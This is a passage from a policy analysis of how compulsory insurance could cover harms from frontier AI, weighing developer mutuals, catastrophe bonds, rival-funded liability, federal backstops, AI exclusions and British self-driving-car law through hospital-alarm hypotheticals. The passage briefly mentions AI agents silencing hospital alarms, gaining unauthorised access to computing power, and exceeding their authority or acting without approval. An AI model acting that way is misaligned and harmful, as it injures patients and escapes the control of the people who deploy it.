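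Suppose five developers each contributed $400 million. The mutual would have $2 billion, but a single large claim could use all of it. If they refilled the fund equally, the developer that caused the accident would bear only a fifth of the cost. That developer would have less reason to be careful unless the other four, who would have reason to watch it, could make it change its behaviour. All five might also need to refill the fund just when the accident had frightened away their customers and investors.

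Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual for American nuclear operators, as a precedent. It insures operators mainly against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns, not against claims by the public. Shipowners' mutual clubs are a closer match because they have insured liability to others for about 170 years. But they spread the cost across thousands of ships, while an AI mutual might have only five or six members.

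Rivals may also refuse to show one another their safety records, or use the mutual to keep new competitors out. In case the developers fail to agree, Trout suggests threatening them with a joint underwriting association, in which the state makes commercial insurers cover the risk together. He expects such an association to cost more than a mutual and do less for safety.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of insurers. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the losses. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

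AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates what this would cost. It assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is so uncertain:

yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money raised

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. The article predicts that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Its 2% figure and its growth forecast are both guesses, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on.

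The main advantage of a bond is that the money is set aside in advance, so victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent. The main difficulty is deciding when to release it. A court judgment is accurate but might come after the bond expires. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, allows faster payment, but that event might happen without hurting anyone. A model could also cause harm, for example by silencing a hospital's alarms, without meeting the condition for payment.

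Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect share prices. An AI disaster probably would affect them, so investors could lose money on the bond and on their technology shares at once. Trout and colleagues point out that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that someone still has to assess the developer before investors can price its bond. AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might, but investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the product.

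### Shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that other frontier developers pay what the liable developer can't. He bases this on the state guaranty system, in which solvent insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. The idea resembles the retrospective premiums that nuclear operators owe after an accident at another company's plant.

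This could raise much more than a bond, because some of the other developers are among the world's richest companies. It would also give each developer a reason to share safety research and watch its rivals. Friedman would let the system be combined with insurance, so that it applied only after the policy and the developer's own money had run out.

One weakness is that his formula measures a developer's size better than its care. A large, careful developer might owe more for a rival's accident than a small, reckless developer would. Rivals also can't inspect a company or refuse to cover it, as an insurer can, unless the law lets them. The liable developer's incentives barely change, since it would lose everything in such an accident anyway. Without a cap on each company's share, one catastrophe could bankrupt the careful developers too.

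### A federal backstop

The government could promise in advance to pay for losses above a certain amount. Stetler proposes that it act as a reinsurer. Weil points to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which has a $100 billion annual cap that Congress could change. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI but introduce it in stages.

Taxpayers would then carry part of the risk while developers kept the profits. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. But they argue that the government already bears much of this risk, because it would face great pressure to help after a disaster. If it committed to help beforehand, it could at least charge developers a fee and require better security in return. It could also share summary results from classified tests of AI models, which would help insurers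 set prices.

A backstop also needs a rule to decide which losses count. CSIS notes that the locations of reactors are known and that a reactor accident happens in one place. A faulty model, however, could cause losses at thousands of businesses, many of which had combined it with other software. An official would have to decide whether those losses came from one AI catastrophe or from thousands of ordinary software failures.

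### One $5 billion claim

Suppose the model from the hospital case is running in 200 hospitals. An update makes it silence alarms in all of them over one weekend, and courts award an average of $25 million per hospital, or $5 billion in total. The developer has $1.1 billion. The table shows how a hypothetical insurance programme could divide the cost.

| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
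| Developer's retention | $100 million | $0.1 billion |
| Commercial insurers | $400 million | $0.5 billion |
| Developers' mutual | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| Developer's remaining assets | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Rival developers, up to a cap | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Federal government | $500 million | $5.0 billion |

Without any of these arrangements, the patients would share $1.1 billion, or 22% of what they were owed. The insurance and the bond would raise that to 70% without help from rivals or the government.

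In this version the developer loses all its money before its rivals pay anything. If the rivals paid first, the developer might survive at their expense, which would be unfair and would weaken its reason to be careful. The law should also send the bond money directly to the patients, because the developer's other creditors might otherwise claim part of it in a bankruptcy.

The result depends heavily on whether the policies treat the weekend as one accident or 200. If they treat each hospital as a separate accident, every $25 million award falls within the $100 million retention. The insurers and the mutual then owe nothing, and the developer has $1.1 billion to pay the whole $5 billion. Insurers fought a similar dispute after the attack on the World Trade Center, and juries counted one event or two depending on the policy's wording. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies define when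 several losses count as one. A compulsory policy should do this too, and should count all losses from the same model fault as one accident.

A gross negligence exclusion could also spread to the higher layers of a programme, because insurers there often adopt the wording of the policy beneath them. If the commercial insurers excluded gross negligence and the mutual copied their terms, a finding that the developer had ignored its test results could remove $1.9 billion of cover at once. Unless the rivals and the government agreed to pay more, the patients would bear that loss.

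### Can insurers set a price without past losses?

AI losses so far have been too few and too varied for insurers to calculate a useful average. CSIS lists examples ranging from about 800 Canadian dollars, for a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers also may not have access to the most capable models, so they have to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to an industry analysis that CSIS cites.

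Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to risk its money, and it can base that price at first on training compute, safety evaluations and how widely the developer deploys its models. It would charge extra for whatever it couldn't assess, so developers would have a reason to disclose more.

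He is probably right that insurers could find a price, but that price may do little to reward safety. Suppose an insurer charges $24 million a year for $300 million of cover and thinks there is a 1% chance of having to pay it all. Its expected claims are $3 million, and the other $21 million covers uncertainty, capital and expenses. A developer that halved that chance would cut expected claims by only $1.5 million, about 6% of the premium. It could save much more by persuading the insurer that the risk was easy to understand, which might make the developer more transparent without making its model safer.

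Dangers that nobody has imagined are even harder to price. According to Trout, life insurers had priced the risk of a pandemic reasonably well, but insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not expected long lockdowns. He therefore wants insurers to search systematically for new threats.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests copying the Treasury's method for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes one imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The same exercise for AI might have revealed the problem with the 200 hospitals before it happened. It would show insurers how much they could lose in a particular scenario, but not how likely it is.

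### Losses larger than any insurer can pay

Weil and Friedman both use COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, to show how large an AI catastrophe might be. The $5 billion programme would cover about 0.03% of that. Weil concedes that the insurer is itself judgment-proof in such a case, so its premium won't reflect the danger. The insurer could also fail in a smaller disaster if several developers it covered had accidents at once.

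Weil's answer is to make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while the government monitors the most extreme risks. That liability would not deter an insurer much if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway. The government would also need experts who could tell a good assessment from a bad one, but Weil's argument for using insurers is that the government lacks such experts. His proposal would still need a competent public regulator, although one with a narrower job.

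Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary accidents, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, reduce the risk of catastrophes too. That is plausible for containment failures like the one at Hugging Face, but the overlap is smaller for other dangers. Stopping a model from helping someone design a pathogen would prevent few everyday claims, so an insurer with a $2 billion limit would have little financial reason to pay for it unless the policy covered that danger. This is a good argument for Trout's list of catastrophic risks that insurers may not exclude.

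### What about smaller developers?

If an insurer sold $2 billion of cover at a premium of 8% of the limit, it would cost $160 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the figure Reuters reported for Anthropic, would pay about 0.25% of its revenue. The developer in the hospital case has only $60 million and would have to close. A mandate could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, even if they had not asked for a mandate.

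Weil thinks that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, the system is working. That is true if the premium reflects the harm the developer is likely to cause. But if most of the premium is a charge for uncertainty, it could drive a small, careful company out of the market just because it has no record to show an insurer.

Trout suggests that if the mandate applied to smaller developers, the required cover could rise with their activity. Under the 5% formula above, the hospital developer would need the $100 million minimum, which would cost $8 million a year at a premium rate of 8%. It might be able to pay that, but the patients would have at most $160 million towards their $260 million award. A mutual could help by admitting small developers at a price based on inspection, and the law should forbid it from rejecting them merely because they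 compete with its owners. But a small company training a model as dangerous as the leading developers' models should need the same cover as those developers. If it can't get it, the law would have to stop it from training the model or let the public carry the risk.

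## How would minimum insurance work for companies that deploy AI?

A mandate for deployers could apply to millions of businesses, from a hospital whose AI agent controls alarms to a plumber whose chatbot takes bookings, whereas one for developers would apply to only a few companies. Most deployers already have business insurance that might pay for an AI accident, although insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. A mandate limited to dangerous uses would be easier to run than one for every deployer. Britain's law on self-driving cars shows how an insurer could pay the victim first.

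### What a deployer can and cannot control

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* cites a Bain & Company report finding that 95% of American companies use generative AI. Most of them probably couldn't do much harm with it. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, HSB, a Munich Re company that sells AI cover to small businesses, gives examples of harm such as an AI-managed air-conditioning system that creates a slip hazard and a chatbot's installation guide that leads to water damage.

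A deployer usually can't inspect the model, because it runs on the developer's servers. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's admission that even developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

The deployer decides what the model is allowed to do, who supervises it and how quickly to install updates. An insurer can check these things fairly easily. It could ask a hospital whether its AI agent can silence an alarm without a nurse's approval, much as fuel tank insurers asked about a tank's age and material. Premiums might therefore reward careful deployers better than they reward careful developers.

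### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Suppose 2,000 hospitals each have a 0.1% chance per year of an AI accident costing $10 million. An insurer that covers them all expects two accidents a year, costing $20 million in total. If the accidents are independent, $100 million would pay the year's claims in all but about one year in 120,000.

Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, and accidents happen only when a faulty update reaches every hospital at once. If the chance of such an update is 0.1% a year, the average annual cost is still $20 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owe $20 billion in the other. The real risk lies at some unknown point between these two cases.

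Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, as aicentral reports. He was more worried about a failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond by capping what they pay for any one AI provider's failure or excluding such failures. A deployer's policy would then cover its own isolated mistakes but not fully cover a model failure that harmed many people at once.

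Compulsory cover for deployers could still add a lot of money for paying claims. If each of the 200 hospitals in the $5 billion example had a $25 million policy, those policies could pay the whole $5 billion. Insurers could bear the loss more easily if many of them had sold the policies, unless they had all bought reinsurance from the same few companies.

### The cover deployers have now

Most ordinary business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so they may pay for an AI accident as they would for any other. The insurance industry calls this "silent" cover. Hindustan Times reports Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. According to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), general liability insurance might pay for an accident involving a self-driving vehicle, employment practices insurance for discrimination by a hiring tool, and cyber insurance for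 a privacy breach.

Trout found that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. Such coverage is good for victims, but insurers may not have charged for the risk. Trout and colleagues add that when AI losses are spread across several kinds of policy, an insurer can't see how many of its customers are exposed or learn from their claims.

The survey by Leung and colleagues gives a rough picture of what insurers say they cover.

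| Position | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Some insurers say they cover it | False output, copyright infringement, data leaks, biased decisions, a model that becomes less accurate over time |
| Mostly unclear | Attackers running up a company's AI bill, AI components of unknown origin |
| Excluded by some policies | One exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley reaches 39 of the 55 threats |
| No product covers the combined loss | One model's failure causing claims against many insurers at once |

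Insurers took a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations of threat and product. They claimed to cover 53% of these and excluded 20%, and the other 27% were unclear. The 53% figure is probably too high, because it relies on insurers' advertising. A companion study of 3,054 AI incidents found little connection between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered declining accuracy, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

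### Verisk's exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that most American business insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability policies.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
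- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

According to Independent Agent, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Because the definition depends on what a system can do, an agent built on a language model would probably count even if it caused harm only by silencing an alarm, while an older program that only classified heart rhythms might not. The exclusions also apply to any harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that American courts often read broadly.

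It isn't clear how many deployers have lost cover. According to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley had all filed by April to use these forms or similar ones. The article's evidence is a count of 2,369 exclusion records in state filings. This doesn't establish the headline's claim, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show that it has put one in a policy. AIG says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), said insurers were still deciding what to do.

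The three forms might not affect the hospital's patients, because American hospitals usually cover patient injuries under a separate malpractice policy. They would matter more to a visitor knocked over by an AI-controlled delivery robot. But an insurer could add a similar exclusion to a malpractice policy, and Verisk is considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents.

### Marsh's objection

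In October 2026 Nick Studer of the brokerage Marsh wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer insisted on the exclusion. His main reason was that AI will become impossible to separate from the other causes of an accident (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If a nurse misses an alarm after an AI agent has lowered its volume, the insurer and the hospital could spend years arguing about whether the injury arose out of AI.

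Marsh works for the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in broad policies. Its chief executive, John Doyle, also says there have been very few claims, but that is weak evidence about future claims because companies have only recently given AI agents much freedom. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), though presumably from a very low starting point.

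Studer is probably right about the disputes, but silent cover leads to disputes too. Under a mandate, the policy should expressly cover harm involving AI, whatever else contributed to it. Trout and colleagues also favour explicit cover, partly because an insurer that excludes AI stops learning about it.

### Specialist policies for deployers

Some insurers already sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Testudo designed its policy, which covers bodily injury, for companies that use other companies' AI. It initially declined to insure AI developers. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. That policy would cover claims arising when an AI agent exceeds its authority or acts without the required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

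According to Bloomberg Law, some of these policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so a hospital might lose its cover if the developer replaced the model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out almost any large language model. If a mandate only required deployers to buy "AI insurance", they could comply with a nearly useless policy.

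### Self-driving cars

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with a similar problem. When a self-driving car hits someone, the cause might be the owner, the manufacturer or the software, and the victim may have no way of knowing which. The Act requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

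The Act also lets a policy exclude the owner's own injuries if the accident happened because the owner failed to install a software update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay everyone else, but it can recover that money from the owner as far as the policy allows.

The British rule is a good model for companies that deploy AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should require good risk management in return for full cover. If a hospital doesn't meet that requirement, an ordinary policy might leave its patients without compensation. Under the British rule, the hospital would bear the consequences instead.

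The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the duty to pay first but changes which cars it applies to. The 2018 Act covered self-driving cars on a government list, while the new Act covers those that have been authorised. Each authorised vehicle must have a company in good financial standing, typically its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The government aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The British approach is therefore an example of how to write such a law, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

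California puts the duty on the manufacturer instead. A 2012 law requires $5 million in coverage before a manufacturer can test self-driving cars or offer them to the public. From July 2026, a 2024 law lets the police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks traffic rules, but it did not raise the $5 million. That sum may not cover even one serious injury. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million.

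A car is easier to regulate than an AI agent because it has a number plate and usually records whether it was driving itself. A hospital may run dozens of AI tools, and its staff may disagree about which one changed an alarm. A rule that makes the deployer's insurer pay first should also require deployers to log what their agents do.

### One patient, two companies and two insurers

In another hypothetical case, a small developer sells a hospital an agent that decides which alarms reach the nurses. The developer finds that the agent sometimes suppresses real alarms and emails the hospital a safety-critical update, but nobody installs it. Three weeks later the agent suppresses an alarm and a patient suffers brain damage.

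A court awards her $20 million. It assigns 75% of the fault to the hospital for ignoring the warning and 25% to the developer, which could have switched off the old version remotely. The hospital can pay $3 million itself and has a $20 million policy. The developer can pay $1 million itself and has a $10 million policy. Neither policy has a retention.

In some American states each company would owe only its own share, while in others the patient could claim the full $20 million from either company. The table shows what she would receive under each rule.

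| | Each company owes only its share | Either company can owe everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both policies pay | $20 million | $20 million |
| An exclusion removes the hospital's cover | $8 million | $14 million |
| An exclusion removes the developer's cover | $16 million | $20 million |
| Exclusions remove both | $4 million | $4 million |

The hospital's insurer could use an AI exclusion to refuse the claim even if the hospital had been careful. Whether a gross negligence exclusion applied would depend on the court. The ignored email resembles the unread test report in the earlier example, so a court in California would be more likely to find gross negligence than one in Texas. If the jury added punitive damages, the hospital might have to pay them itself. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a standard punitive damages exclusion that Verisk's Insurance Services Office proposed for general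 liability policies from January 2026.

When each company owes only its share, the patient's lawyers have a reason to blame whichever company still has insurance. If the hospital's policy excludes AI and the court splits the fault equally, the patient gets $13 million instead of $8 million. Courts have little experience dividing fault in cases involving AI agents. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at a Washington think tank, who says it is still unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

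A Florida case against Tesla shows that a technology company can owe a lot even when its customer was mostly to blame. The driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and reaching for his phone when the car killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. In 2025 a jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was still about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

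### What the contract changes

Suppose the hospital's contract requires it to reimburse the developer for any claim caused by a missed update. The patient is still owed the same amount, but the hospital now owes the developer $5 million on top of the $15 million it owes her. If the hospital's policy covers such promises, its insurer pays the whole $20 million. If the policy excludes them, as many do, the hospital would pay its $3 million towards the $5 million, and the developer's insurer would bear the other $2 million. Under New York's *Austro* decision, the hospital might have to keep its promise even if the developer had been grossly negligent.

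The promise can also hurt the patient. If the hospital's policy excludes AI, she and the developer's insurer would both claim against the hospital's $3 million. If their claims ranked equally, she would receive $2.25 million, and her total would fall from $8 million to $7.25 million. The law should rank her claim ahead of the insurer's, as it should when an insurer seeks recourse.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud offer to cover their customers for certain intellectual property claims over their models' output, but Leung and colleagues note that providers won't accept open-ended liability for everything their customers do. CSIS adds that AI companies cap their liability by contract, which leaves more of the risk with deployers. Such a cap wouldn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it, but it could limit what the hospital recovers from the developer.

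Under a rule like Britain's, the hospital's insurer would pay the patient all $20 million at once. It could then take over her claim against the developer and recover $5 million. Because the insurer would be using her claim instead of the hospital's, the cap in the contract shouldn't apply. It could also recover money from the hospital, since the hospital should have known that the update was safety-critical. Taking the hospital's last $3 million might harm other patients, so a legislature could cap this recovery at an amount that still gave hospitals a reason to install updates.

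### Every deployer, or only dangerous uses?

Requiring every company that deploys AI to carry insurance would avoid arguments about which uses are dangerous, and it would spread the cost widely. But it would be expensive for the protection it gave. If 5 million businesses each paid $500 a year, the total would be $2.5 billion, much of it from companies that use AI only to draft emails. Many owners might not know that their accounting software contained AI, and the government would struggle to check so many policies.

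A mandate limited to dangerous uses needs a good definition of them. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compulsory insurance pools for healthcare, finance and hiring, to which developers and deployers would contribute. An organisation would have to join if, for example, it used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. The pools would pay victims without requiring proof of fault, then recover the money from a deployer that had ignored rules on human oversight or a developer that had hidden a flaw.

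Compulsory membership would stop careful organisations from leaving the pool to the careless ones. Counting decisions makes less sense for physical danger, though, because a small hospital's tenth AI decision could kill someone. A better test might be whether the system can seriously injure people, or shut down an essential service, before a human can intervene. An agent bought to draft emails would not meet that test, but it would if it later gained control of alarms, so the duty to insure would have to begin whenever a deployer gave its AI such a power.

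The simplest reform would be to ban AI exclusions in insurance that is already compulsory, such as cover for drivers, employers and some doctors. Wisconsin's rules on malpractice policies may already have this effect. Nobody would have to buy a second policy, although premiums might rise.

| | Who needs a new policy | Would the patient's injury be covered? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
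| Mandate for all deployers | Potentially millions of businesses | Yes | High cost for businesses that can do little harm |
| Mandate for dangerous uses | Deployers whose AI could seriously hurt people | Yes, if controlling alarms counts | Misses dangers the law didn't anticipate |
| Ban on AI exclusions in existing compulsory cover | Nobody | Only if the hospital already had to insure | Doesn't help where insurance is voluntary |

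A legislature could combine the last two by banning AI exclusions in existing compulsory policies and requiring new cover only for dangerous uses that those policies miss. A minimum of $25 million for these uses would have been enough to pay the patient in full, and some specialist insurers already offer that much. Higher minimums would make sense for deployers whose systems could hurt many people at once. But if one model failed at thousands of hospitals, the hospitals' insurers would seek repayment from the developer, whose policy and assets might cover only a small part of the insurers' payouts.
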